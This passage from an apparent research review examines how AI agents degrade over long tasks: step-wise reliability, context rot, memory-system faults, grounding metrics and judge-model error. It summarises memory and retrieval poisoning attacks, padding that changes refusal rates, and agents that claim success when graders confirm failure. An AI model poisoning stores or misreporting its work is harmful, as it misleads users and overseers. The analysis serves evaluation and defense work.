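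Mittal starts from a simple model of reliability. If each step succeeds with probability $r$, independently of the others, a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability

$$P(H) = r^H$$

With $r = 0.95$, this gives 90% at 2 steps and 19% at 32. A curve of this shape fitted 28 of the 36 model-task combinations better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. The decline was steepest in ToolQA. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in every run at 2 and 4 steps, 67% at 8 and 27% at 16. No model exceeded 33% at 16 steps. GPT-4o-mini went from 100% at 4 steps to 20% at 8. Each figure seems to come from only 15 runs, so small differences between models mean little.

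To separate the effect of steps from that of context length, Mittal ran the first three tasks in three ways. In the natural version, the operations arrived one per turn and the model kept the full history. The compressed version also delivered one operation per turn, but the harness carried forward only a short state and a window of recent history. The padded version delivered all the operations in a single turn and, despite its name, contained no filler.

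The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. If $b$ is the change in log-odds each time the number of steps doubles, then

$$\ln\frac{P(H)}{1-P(H)} = \ln\frac{P(2)}{1-P(2)} + b\log_2\frac{H}{2}$$

Mittal estimated $b$ at −0.44 for the natural version, −0.69 for the compressed version and −0.40 for the single-turn version. The natural and single-turn estimates are statistically indistinguishable.

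Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of 2-step tasks. Its odds of success are 9 to 1, and the log-odds are $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. Going from 2 steps to 32 takes four doublings. With the natural slope, the log-odds fall to $2.20 - 4 \times 0.44 = 0.44$, which is a success rate of 61%. With the compressed slope of −0.69, the odds halve at every doubling, and the log-odds fall to $2.20 - 4 \times 0.69 = -0.56$, which is a success rate of 36%.

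| Steps | Full history (−0.44) | Shortened history (−0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 85% | 82% |
| 8 | 79% | 69% |
| 16 | 71% | 53% |
| 32 | 61% | 36% |

The 61% is far above the 19% from $r^H$, although both start from 90%. The slopes pool many models and tasks, some of which hardly decline, so they describe an average of many curves rather than how any one agent declines. The paper's forecasts have the same problem. Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success on tasks of 8 steps, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%. The 42% might come from averaging the separate curves, but it can't come from 0.61 alone. A team that wants to predict its own agent's reliability would have to measure the curve on its own tasks.

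Accuracy per step also fell during long runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Agents rarely recovered after an error, and in these tasks a wrong balance or link makes every later step wrong. Errors in office work are usually easier to correct, because the assistant can search the mailbox again. The agents in *3D GameDev Arena* worked on their games for around a thousand model calls, with tests and a half-built program to check their work against, so a collapse within 16 steps does not describe current agents in general.

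### How far the two studies conflict

Mittal concludes that the decline comes from the number of steps, not context length, while Du and colleagues conclude that length alone can cause a decline. The results are compatible because Du and colleagues changed the length and kept the problem the same, whereas Mittal increased the number of steps in every version and added no filler. Thirty-two short operations also fill very little of a context window, so Mittal's study provides little evidence about what happens at 30,000 tokens or more.

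The compressed version in Mittal's study is weak evidence against an effect of length because shortening the history also removed some of the model's own earlier work. Du and colleagues shortened the input but kept the evidence, and performance improved. The steeper slope in Mittal's study shows that losing useful history can hurt performance more than a shorter context helps it.

Other studies of agents show how this happens. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a computer terminal, describes a run in which a wrong setting made 98.3% of full summaries fail, leaving the agents with only a short fragment of their history. They repeated work they had already finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), agents succeeded less often as the harness compressed their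 context into a smaller window. They lost consistency faster than they lost the ability to succeed at all, since the chance that all three attempts succeeded fell faster than the chance that at least one did.

Evidence also suggests that a shorter context helps. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of web programming over many turns, Claude Sonnet 4 improved on one score from 42.0 to 47.8 when the testers cut its output limit from 30,000 to 10,000 tokens. It scored 76.1 when it received everything in one turn, so most of the loss from working over many turns remained. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) trained a small agent model to reason over long inputs, without changing the harness, and raised its scores on two web-search benchmarks by 4.8 and 7.0 points. These gains suggest that context length affects how well agents perform.

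A direct test of the two factors would run tasks of 2 and 32 steps, each with and without 30,000 tokens of neutral filler, and keep the full history in every case. It would also need current models, because both studies relied mostly on models from 2024, and the closed models Du and colleagues tested were already much less sensitive to length than the small open ones.

Developers have moved towards keeping an agent's history available without keeping all of it in the context. OpenAI says an experimental feature in Codex lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks, and that access to its own notes improved its play in a card game three times as much as it did for Opus 4.8. Both companies are describing their own products, and the single game isn't a controlled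 test of the effect of length.

### Giving up in a long search

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found that search agents commonly fail by giving up while most of their context window is still empty. For example, the employee might ask which supplier first proposed a penalty clause, and the assistant might run thirty searches without success, then reply that it could not determine the answer.

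Xia and colleagues ran four large open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on three benchmarks of hard search questions. A judge model classified each run by whether the agent gave up, answered while admitting doubt, answered confidently, or ran out of turns or context. Its labels matched those of human experts on 98.7% of 300 runs. Confident wrong answers were more common in short runs. In longer runs, agents mostly failed by giving up or by giving wrong answers while admitting doubt, and this shift came well before the context window was full. Xia and colleagues call these two endings inconclusive search failures.

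Hard questions lead to long runs, but difficulty does not seem to be the only explanation, because these endings were also common among the failures on questions that the same model usually answered correctly. Xia and colleagues also measured the share of steps without progress in each GLM-4.7 run on one benchmark. Failures became more common as either this share or the run's length increased, when the other was similar. The accumulated record of failed searches therefore seems to matter along with the number of tokens. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that models make more errors when their context contains earlier errors.

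Asking the agents to keep searching hardly helped. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions, up to two such requests lowered GLM-4.7's rate of inconclusive failures from 58.2% to 57.8%. Changing the context helped much more. Xia and colleagues tried seven ways of doing this, including summarising the history, discarding old tool results and handing parts of the search to a sub-agent that returns only its findings. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-397B on BrowseComp, with a limit of 100 turns per run.

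| Method | Correct | Inconclusive failure | No answer in time | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| Summary at 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 41.7 |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

Summarising at 32,000 tokens cut inconclusive failures by 51 percentage points, almost eliminating them, but accuracy rose by only 11.6 points because many more runs reached the limit without an answer. Lowering the threshold from 64,000 tokens to 32,000 changed accuracy by less than the variation between repeats. The agents also made more than twice as many tool calls as with the full history, so some of the improvement comes from searching longer. Xia and colleagues accept this and describe context management as a way to use more computation on a question.

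Across the three benchmarks, sub-agents raised Qwen's average accuracy from 54.4% to 64.9%. GLM-4.7, the weaker agent, improved most when the harness summarised its context once it reached a set length (51.8% to 60.4%). It did almost as well, with fewer tool calls, when the harness kept the last three turns and summarised the rest.

The paper's remedy runs the agent eight times without changing how each run works, discards the runs that ended in giving up or doubt, and picks an answer from the rest. Filtering added 2.6 to 4.9 points on average, depending on the model and how the harness picked the answer. For Qwen with a majority vote, it raised the average score from 64.9% to 69.4%. A single run scored 54.4%, so most of the improvement came from running the agent eight times, which takes roughly eight times the compute. The paper tested only open models because providers usually hide the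 reasoning of closed ones. The same pattern may not hold for coding or office work.

### Refusals in a padded context

Long contexts can also change whether an agent refuses a harmful request. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents with simulated tools harmful tasks, such as fraud, and comparable harmless ones. They used the easiest version of the tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions, to reduce the effect of planning ability.

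Adding random tokens after the task raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. With the same padding, Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to half its initial level according to the main text. GPT-5's rate stayed high, and DeepSeek-V3.1's changed little until the padding nearly filled its context window.

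Neither direction is a reliable sign of safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third, which looks like an improvement, but its score on harmless tasks fell by half, from 80% to 40%. If the ability to do any task halved, and the share of harmful tasks it did not refuse went from 95% to 60%, the expected harmful score would be

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.60}{0.95} \approx 0.32$$

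of its original level, close to the measured third. This is a rough calculation, since the benchmark gives partial credit for tasks the agent refuses midway, but it suggests that lost capability accounts for more of the fall than the extra refusals do. Grok 4 Fast refused less often at 200,000 tokens, yet by then it completed none of the harmless tasks either, so the lower refusal rate did not make it a more capable accomplice.

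The kind of padding affected performance even at equal length, so distraction had an effect separate from the number of tokens. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks with fiction as padding, followed by related encyclopaedia articles, random tokens, and finally a list of other tasks it was supposed to ignore. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance also fell more slowly when the padding came before the task, which left the request close to the point where the agent had to act on it.

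Some agents refused only after calling a tool. With Grok 4 Fast, these delayed refusals made up a larger share of all refusals in longer contexts. A test that records only whether the agent refused would count such a run as safe, even if the agent had gathered the information for the harmful step before refusing.

These models are old now, and Hadeliya and colleagues accessed most of them through an outside provider whose filters may have caused some of the refusals. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests 15 models with a newer design, which scatters fragments of a harmful request through up to 64,000 tokens and asks a neutral question, so the model has to piece the request together before it can refuse. It tests answers to questions, not actions with tools. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that compressing the input into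 a model's internal representations can also weaken refusals, so shortening the context is not automatically safer. Nobody appears to have repeated the padding test with agents running on GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models.

Refusal rates are only indirect evidence of whether the office assistant will follow one firm's rule about outside mail. ConPACT provides more direct evidence, because a long history lowered compliance with users' rules in its tests even without compaction.

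## Answers and actions the evidence does not support

An assistant with four hundred emails in its context may report a delivery date that appears in none of them. It can make the same mistake with only five emails if it saved the wrong date last week, if its search missed the right date, or if it found the right date but gave a different one.

### Grounding and truth

An output is grounded if it is supported by the evidence the agent had when it produced the output. An output is true if it matches the world, and it can have either property without the other. Suppose the employee asks which delivery date the supplier proposes, and the supplier in fact proposes 14 May.

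| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The supplier's mail proposes 14 May, and the assistant reports 14 May | A forged mail proposes 2 June, and the assistant reports 2 June |
| Ungrounded | The search finds no date, and the assistant guesses 14 May | The search finds no date, and the assistant guesses 20 May |

A test that checks only whether answers are true will pass an assistant that guesses correctly without evidence and fail one that accurately reports what a forged document says. Both results mislead developers, who overlook the assistant's habit of guessing in the first case and blame the assistant for a bad source in the second.

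Testers can estimate how many correct answers are guesses by asking the same questions without the evidence. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) did this with LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 17.6% of the questions correctly without the history. Up to six of those percentage points may be correct refusals, since 30 of the 500 questions have no answer in the history.

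The verdict also depends on which evidence the tester counts. Suppose the assistant finds last month's note, which gives the date as 2 June, but never opens this morning's mail, which gives it as 14 May. If it reports 2 June, the answer is grounded in its context but not in everything it could have read. The tester can count only the context to test the model, or include the memory store and the mailbox to test the whole agent.

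### Where grounding breaks

The evidence can go missing or lose its effect at six points, and each has its own test.

| What went wrong | In the office assistant | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never stored the item | It has no note of the new date | Search the store with the source text as well as the question |
| It stored the item wrongly | The note has 14 June | Answer once from the note alone and once from the original mail |
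| The search missed the item | The note is right but stays in the store | Put the note directly into the context |
| The item is out of date | The search returns last month's date | Delete the old note and ask again |
| Other evidence conflicts with it | Both dates are in the context | Swap an unrelated item for a contradictory one of the same size |
| The model ignored it | Only 14 May is in the context, but the answer is 2 June | Supply only the correct evidence, then remove it and see whether the answer changes |

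The removal test can also show that a right answer has the wrong basis. If the assistant still answers 14 May without the mail, it didn't need the mail. But the tester has to remove every copy of the date, or a second mail may still support the answer.

It is hard to prove that something is absent from a memory store, because a search can miss evidence that is there. *EvalMem* (2026), a framework for locating faults in memory systems, found that an ordinary search using the question missed 29.8% of the evidence known to be in the store. Adding the source text to the query and searching in several rounds reduced this to 4.4%. A tester using the weaker search would have mistaken many retrieval faults for storage faults.

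*EvalMem* examined seven memory systems on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. On average, the systems got 31.9% of the questions wrong. Wrong answers with retrieval faults made up 22.1% of all questions, or about 69% of the wrong answers. Those with storage faults made up 7.7% of all questions and those with answering faults 6.5%, though one answer can have several faults. Returning more items improved accuracy only up to eight to ten items. Beyond that, accuracy fell as further items added distraction.

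He and colleagues supplied the correct evidence in two forms, as the original conversation turns and as the entries that each memory system had made from them. For two of the systems, MAGMA and LightMem, both forms gave similar scores, far above the systems' normal ones. The systems had stored the facts but their searches were not finding them, typically because a system had split a fact over several entries, mixed it with unrelated material, or reworded it so that it no longer resembled the question. MemoryOS kept 98.4% of sampled facts intact but still scored ten points below a plain search of the raw history on LongMemEval. *DyadMem* (2026) found a similar gap with 20 models, which answered well when given the correct memories and much worse when the whole memory system had to supply them.

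### Errors in storing, updating and answering

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) checked memory systems after each session instead of only at the end. The benchmark has 20 simulated users, about 15,000 facts to store and 3,467 questions. A longer version pads each user's history to a million tokens with irrelevant dialogue. GPT-4o wrote the answers from whatever the memory system returned. The table gives results for the shorter and then the longer version.

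| System | Facts stored | Updates made correctly | Answers correct | Answers wrong or invented | Left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.07% → 81.90% | 62.11% → 65.25% | 67.23% → 64.44% | 15.17% → 16.61% | 17.59% → 18.95% |
| Zep | Not measured | 47.28% → 37.35% | 55.47% → 50.19% | 21.92% → 22.51% | 22.62% → 27.30% |
| Supermemory | 41.53% → 53.02% | 16.37% → 17.01% | 54.07% → 53.77% | 22.24% → 22.21% | 23.69% → 24.02% |
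| Mem0 | 42.91% → 3.23% | 25.50% → 1.45% | 53.02% → 28.11% | 19.17% → 17.29% | 27.81% → 54.60% |
| Memobase | 14.55% → 6.18% | 5.20% → 4.10% | 35.33% → 33.60% | 29.97% → 29.46% | 34.71% → 36.96% |

Most failed updates were omissions. On the shorter version, Mem0 missed 74.02% of the updates, since it couldn't revise facts it had never stored, and got only 0.45% wrong.

MemOS stored the most, but also stored the most falsehoods. The benchmark's dialogues include false statements by the assistant that the user never confirms. MemOS stored more than half of these on the shorter version of the benchmark and over 70% on the longer one.

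HaluMem and MemOS share several authors, so other comparisons are useful. In *EvalMem*'s tests, MemOS came fourth of seven on LoCoMo and sixth on LongMemEval.

Later systems are much better at storing and updating memories, but their answers have improved less. On the shorter version, *MemReader* (2026), a model trained to extract memories, stored 96.57% of the facts and made 94.55% of the updates correctly, but MemOS gave the most correct answers. On the longer version, the system in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) stored 90.66% of the facts, and it made 83.33% of the updates and answered 70.75% of the questions correctly.

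### Current results on LongMemEval

Each history in LongMemEval's standard version has about 115,000 tokens across about 50 sessions. He et al. ran eleven memory systems on it and compared them with plain retrieval, which searches the raw history and puts the best matches into the context. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No history | 17.6% |
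| The whole history | 84.0% |
| Results of one plain search | 82.0% |
| Results of two rounds of plain search | 90.0% |
| Output of a memory system | 63.0–84.0% |
| Only the correct evidence | 92.8% |

None of the eleven systems matched two rounds of plain search, although two beat a single search. The scores for memory systems come from a subset of 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. In the last row, the model had exactly the right evidence and still failed on 7.2% of the questions, which limits how much better retrieval could help.

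Published LongMemEval scores vary too much to compare across papers. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.60% for its own system and lists it beside scores that other developers reported. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system reached 58.0% with Qwen-3.5-9B. A-Mem scored 70.4% with a smaller Qwen model in tests by He and colleagues, so the setup evidently matters as much as the memory system.

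The benchmark also favours plain search because many of its questions ask for something the user once stated. On MINT-Eval, whose questions more often require combining facts, two memory systems beat two rounds of plain search by three to four points with GPT-5.6 Luna.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a successor to LongMemEval, tests what an agent has learned from its own work. It has 451 questions about recordings of web agents, with up to 115 million tokens of history per question. The strongest plain-retrieval baseline scored 48.5%. OpenAI's Codex, searching the recordings as files, scored 69.3%, and the paper's extension of that approach scored 72.5%. Results also depended on the form of the evidence, even when the model had the right evidence. GPT-5.4-mini answered 65.3% of the answerable questions from complete recordings, some of which exceeded its context window,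 and 86.3% from short extracts with notes.

### Facts that have changed

A stale memory is one that was true when the agent stored it but no longer is. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stale memory does harm even when the current fact is also in the context. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one. In one condition, the models saw the current fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the obsolete version of the fact took the place of one unrelated statement, so the amount of text stayed the same.

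Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly without the obsolete statement. With it, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and in all 50 errors the model gave the obsolete answer. But the obsolete statements often matched common knowledge, while the updates were invented. For example, the current "fact" was that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the obsolete statement named its real author, Beaumarchais. The errors may therefore come partly from what the models learned in training. Repeating the test with fictional people would separate the effect of training from that of the obsolete statement.

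Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, work out when stale entries make a memory worse than none. Let $\xi$ be the chance that the search returns a stale entry, $\eta$ the chance that the agent then follows it, and $b$ the benefit of the entries that are still current. Memory does net harm when

$$\xi\eta > b$$

If the search returns a stale entry 60% of the time and the agent follows it as often as Qwen2.5 did (55.4%), the loss is about 33 percentage points. At Qwen3's rate of 12.2%, the loss is about 7 points, which useful memories could easily outweigh.

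In one simulation, the correct way to do a task reversed partway through. After that, the task succeeded 21.0% of the time with a memory that only added entries, 30.9% with no memory, and 95.0% with a memory that withdrew contradicted entries. The simulation used scripted programs instead of a language model, and they recognised without error which entries concerned the same subject, so the 95.0% is closer to a best case than to a forecast for an office assistant.

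Real updates are often less explicit. Suppose the assistant has a note that Ruth approves delivery dates, and a later mail mentions that Ruth has handed over all projects and moved to another plant. The assistant has to infer that Ruth no longer approves dates, because nobody has written it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such cases, with three questions about each. The table covers the easier half, in which both statements concern the same attribute of the user.

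| Question | In the office assistant | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | "Does Ruth still approve dates?" | 92.0% | 76.0% | 35.0% |
| Needs the new fact | "Who should approve these dates?" | 71.0% | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Assumes the old fact | "Draft Ruth's approval request" | 30.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of the existing models, at 55.2%. These models date from early 2026, so current ones may do better, but the order of the rows is still informative. Testers who ask only the direct question will overestimate how well the agent uses its updates.

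Some of the low scores are debatable. A user's assumption is evidence too, and it is newer than anything in the store. The employee may know that Ruth kept this one duty, so asking might be the best response. In the harder half of the test, where one change implies another, a user's mention of a scorpion in a boot is treated as a sign that they have moved away from Portland, but they could be on holiday.

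LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but 99.0% of the answers still failed. The fault began when LightMem received the new fact. Its search found the old entry in 60.5% of cases, but the system classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

### Claims that lose their limits

Consolidation can keep a claim accurate and still change what the agent may do with it. Suppose the supplier writes that Karin has joined the project team. The assistant could store "According to the supplier, Karin is on the team" or just "Karin is on the team". The second note looks the same as one based on the employee's own word, so the assistant may send Karin internal mail. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. It can happen even when the claim is true and contains no instruction.

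In their definition, $\Pi$ is the set of uses that the source permits and $\widehat{\Pi}$ the set that the stored note implies. Authority collapses when consolidation erases the distinctions needed to prevent

$$\widehat{\Pi} \nsubseteq \Pi$$

The test used 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim and led to the same later task, but in one the user stated the claim, and in the other it came only from a source that could not authorise the action, such as a tool result. The test combined seven ways of writing memories, most adapted from existing products, with seven models. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, GPT-5.5 with a version of Mem0's instructions, stored none of the unauthorised claims.

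The count of 48 shows how widespread the failure is, but it includes any combination that failed in even one of 350 cases. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims entered memory with too much authority, 8.2% entered with their limits intact, and 74.0% never entered. About two thirds of the stored claims had lost their limits, and the overall rate was low mostly because so few claims were stored. When the researchers marked the claim as something to keep, the rate for one set of instructions rose from 21.6% to 55.8%.

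Seven models received the bare claim and the later task in a test of the effect on their actions. They took the action in 50.3% of cases where the source did not permit it and 49.4% of cases where it did, so they had essentially no way to tell the two apart. Naming the source in the note lowered the rate of unauthorised actions only to 40.5%, while a separate label with the correct authority lowered it to 5.8%. In a complete run from history to action, labels assigned by a model reduced unauthorised actions from 59 of 350 to none, and legitimate tasks succeeded about as often as before.

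Agents can also store a user's claim in their notes with more confidence than the user expressed. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which this sometimes happened. Editing those notes made the agents rely on them less. If the employee writes "I think Karin has joined", the note should record that the employee is unsure.

### Documents against the model's own knowledge

A model also has knowledge from training, which may disagree with a document. If it learned that the supplier's factory is in Lyon and a new contract says Turin, the assistant should normally follow the contract. The models that Poikarayil and colleagues tested gave the invented answers from the context to all 74 questions when nothing else in the context disagreed. But the prompt told them to use only the supplied statements, and both are small open models, so the result doesn't measure how often current frontier models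 would do this in ordinary use.

How much a document persuades a model depends on the type of fact and the wording. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time. This is unfortunate because people most need fresh documents for those facts. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), models often follow coherent text presented as authoritative, though newer models may check it more against what they know.

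An attacker can exploit this willingness by adding documents to a collection that the agent searches. PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack, succeeded in about 90% of cases by planting five texts per targeted question in collections of millions. *DenialRAG* uses a single document that gives the false answer and explains away the correct one, so the model reads a resolution of the conflict before it answers. An answer based on such a document is false but still grounded in a source, so a better grounding score would not prevent it.

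### When the evidence is missing

If no mail contains a date, the assistant should say so. In *HaluMem*, when the share of facts that Mem0 stored fell from 42.91% to 3.23%, unanswered questions nearly doubled, while wrong or invented answers fell slightly. A nearly empty memory may therefore be less misleading than one with the wrong entries.

*EvalMem* tested refusal directly. GPT-4o-mini invented an answer despite clean evidence on 1.4% of all 1,986 LoCoMo questions, which is about 6% of the 446 that have no answer. On about 9% of the unanswerable questions, a different kind of failure occurred alongside misleading search results. An assistant that finds an old date for a different order is probably more likely to invent an answer than one that finds nothing.

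### Measuring grounding

Four measures cover most of what a tester needs:

- The supported share is the proportion of claims in the output that the evidence supports.
- Citation recall is the proportion of claims that their own citations support.
- Citation precision is the proportion of citations that support the claim they accompany.
- Correct abstention is the proportion of unanswerable questions that the agent declines to answer.

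Suppose the assistant's summary makes five claims and has four citations. Two claims cite the right mail. The third is in the contract, but the assistant cites a mail that doesn't mention it. The fourth is in a mail, but has no citation. The fifth, that Ruth has approved the dates, appears nowhere, though it cites the supplier's mail. Then

$$\text{supported share} = \frac{4}{5} = 80\%, \qquad \text{citation recall} = \frac{2}{5} = 40\%, \qquad \text{citation precision} = \frac{2}{4} = 50\%$$

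The summary is mostly grounded, but an employee who checked the citations would confirm only two claims. The 80% also does not reflect differences in the claims' importance. The invented approval could do more harm than all the other errors combined.

Correct abstention is the share of unanswerable questions that the assistant declines to answer. If 10 of 50 questions have no answer in the mailbox and the assistant declines 7 of those 10, it scores 70%. An assistant that declined all 50 would score 100%, so the tester also has to report how many of the 40 answerable questions it declined.

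When an agent acts, each argument of its tool call can be treated as a claim that needs evidence. To send Karin a message with the date 14 May, the agent needs evidence that the date is right and that Karin is allowed to receive the message. To catch lucky guesses, *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) counts memory as accurate only if the retrieved material is relevant, covers the key facts and contributes to the answer. In most such tests, a model judges whether the evidence supports a claim. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines how a judge model's own knowledge can conflict with the reference answer it is supposed to apply.

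## Measuring the loss of stable behaviour

An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so a tester has to decide in advance which parts must stay the same. The office assistant can harmlessly word its summary differently each day or search the mailbox in a different order. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on the same tasks five times each. The agents chose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order. A test that required an identical sequence of tool calls would fail many runs in which nothing went wrong.

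### A list of outcomes

"Stable behaviour" becomes testable once the tester replaces it with a list of outcomes and a place to check each one.

| Outcome that must not change | Where the tester checks it |
|---|---|
| The project team receives the supplier's current dates | The colleagues' inboxes, compared with the supplier's mail |
| No mail goes to an outside address | The sent folder |
| No outsider's claim about the firm becomes a trusted note | The memory store, before and after the run |
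| The rule about outside mail stays in force | The context after compaction, and a later request that would break the rule |
| The employee learns what the assistant did | The reply, compared with the sent folder and the store |

Only the last outcome depends on the agent's reply, and the reply is weak evidence for the others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran the graders of 108 tasks from *Agents' Last Exam* on the agents' saved outputs and compared the results with the agents' closing messages. All five agent configurations had runs in which the agent claimed success but the grader confirmed a failure. These claims were false, but the comparison does not show whether the agents knew that.

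Stored state needs a separate check because damage to it may not affect the current task. After some poisoned trajectories, Yang and colleagues asked the agent a question about older, harmless conversations. Poisoning barely changed how many tasks the agents completed, but it made their answers to these questions worse with three of the five memory systems.

### Checks by code and by model

Code that reads the agent's tool calls, like ConstraintRot's check for violations, gives the same result every time, but it detects only the failures its author anticipated. For example, a check of the sent folder would miss a contract pasted into a calendar invitation. A benchmark's expected answers can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

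Testers usually have a model judge whether a summary still contains a rule, because the answer depends on meaning. Chen had three judge models from different families score 81 compacted contexts from ConstraintRot, and pairs of judges agreed in 62 to 83% of cases. One judge labelled every context as having lost the rule. It still matched the majority verdict 78% of the time, because that verdict was "lost" for 63 of the 81 contexts.

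Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance from how often each judge gives each verdict,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For the judge that always said "lost", observed agreement and chance agreement are both 78%, so kappa is zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends chance-corrected measures for safety judges in general. Chen's violation rates don't depend on the judges, and the link between lost rules and violations still held under the majority vote. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 cases where it was kept and in 40% of the 63 where it was lost.

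Judges can do much better than this on a well-defined question. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), a study of attacks on agent memory, the judge agreed with the final human labels in 88 to 90% of cases, about as often as two people agreed with each other (88.5 to 92%). But good agreement on ordinary outputs may not carry over to outputs produced under attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 jailbreak responses that one judge had marked as harmful and, by the paper's counts, rated only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on average. These cases were difficult because an automatic judge had already selected them, and some of the attacks generate thousands of responses and keep whichever one the judge accepts. A red team that uses a judge's verdicts to improve its attacks also risks selecting outputs that the judge wrongly marks as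 harmful.

### How judge errors change a rate

Let $a$ be the true violation rate, $s$ the share of real violations that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate is

$$r = sa + f(1-a)$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example of two systems that both fail in 50% of cases. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports a failure rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. It catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless responses, while for the second system those rates are 90% and 30%. A tester therefore has to measure the judge's errors separately for each agent being compared.

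Rare violations suffer most. Suppose a judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs. If the assistant really breaks the rule in 1% of runs, the judge will report 5.9%, and about five out of six reported violations will be false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this by solving the equation for the true rate:

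$$a = \frac{r-f}{s-f} = \frac{0.059-0.05}{0.95-0.05} = 0.01$$

The tester has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from human-labelled cases, and small errors in these estimates can change the corrected rate a lot. With $f$ estimated at 4%, the corrected rate would be 2.1%, but at 6% it would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections become unstable when the labelled set is small. For a rare and serious violation, it is probably better for a person to read every run the judge flags and a sample of those it doesn't.

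### The same name for different measures

MPBench and MemoryDojo both report an "attack success rate" and a "retrieval success rate", but the names refer to different events.

| Name | In MPBench | In MemoryDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The attacker's directive is in the memory store after the session | The agent carries out the attacker's aim in the session where it first reads the hostile text |
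| Retrieval success rate | A stored directive changes what the agent does in a later session | Hostile text is among the memories placed in a later session's context |

The attack success rates in MPBench and MemoryDojo measure different stages of an attack, so the 34.25% for OpenClaw in MPBench can't be compared directly with the 25.27% for A-MEM, with the plain text, in MemoryDojo. The MemoryDojo figure that corresponds to MPBench's is insertion success, which was 98.92% for A-MEM. The retrieval success rates can't be compared directly either. A-MEM's was 89.84% and Hermes's was 64.70%, but the agent with A-MEM acted on the hostile text in only 21.02% of later sessions. Even when the stages are matched, the attacks and models differ, so the numbers can't be used to rank the systems.

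Attack success rates can also be based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method was scored on the best of 392 responses per request, and the older method on only one. They compare this to judging a new drug by survival after two years and the old drug by survival after three.

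### Multiplying the stages

Of the hostile commands that OpenClaw stored, Dash and colleagues found that 13.79% of those delayed until the user replied and 44.23% of the immediate ones changed the agent's later behaviour. Multiplying the share that reached memory by the share that then had an effect gives, for delayed and immediate commands in turn,

$$0.6789 \times 0.1379 \approx 9.4\%, \qquad 0.1825 \times 0.4423 \approx 8.1\%$$

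A nearly fourfold difference in writing has shrunk to 1.3 points. MPBench has 3,240 attack cases in six classes, or about 540 per class, so a gap this small could easily be chance.

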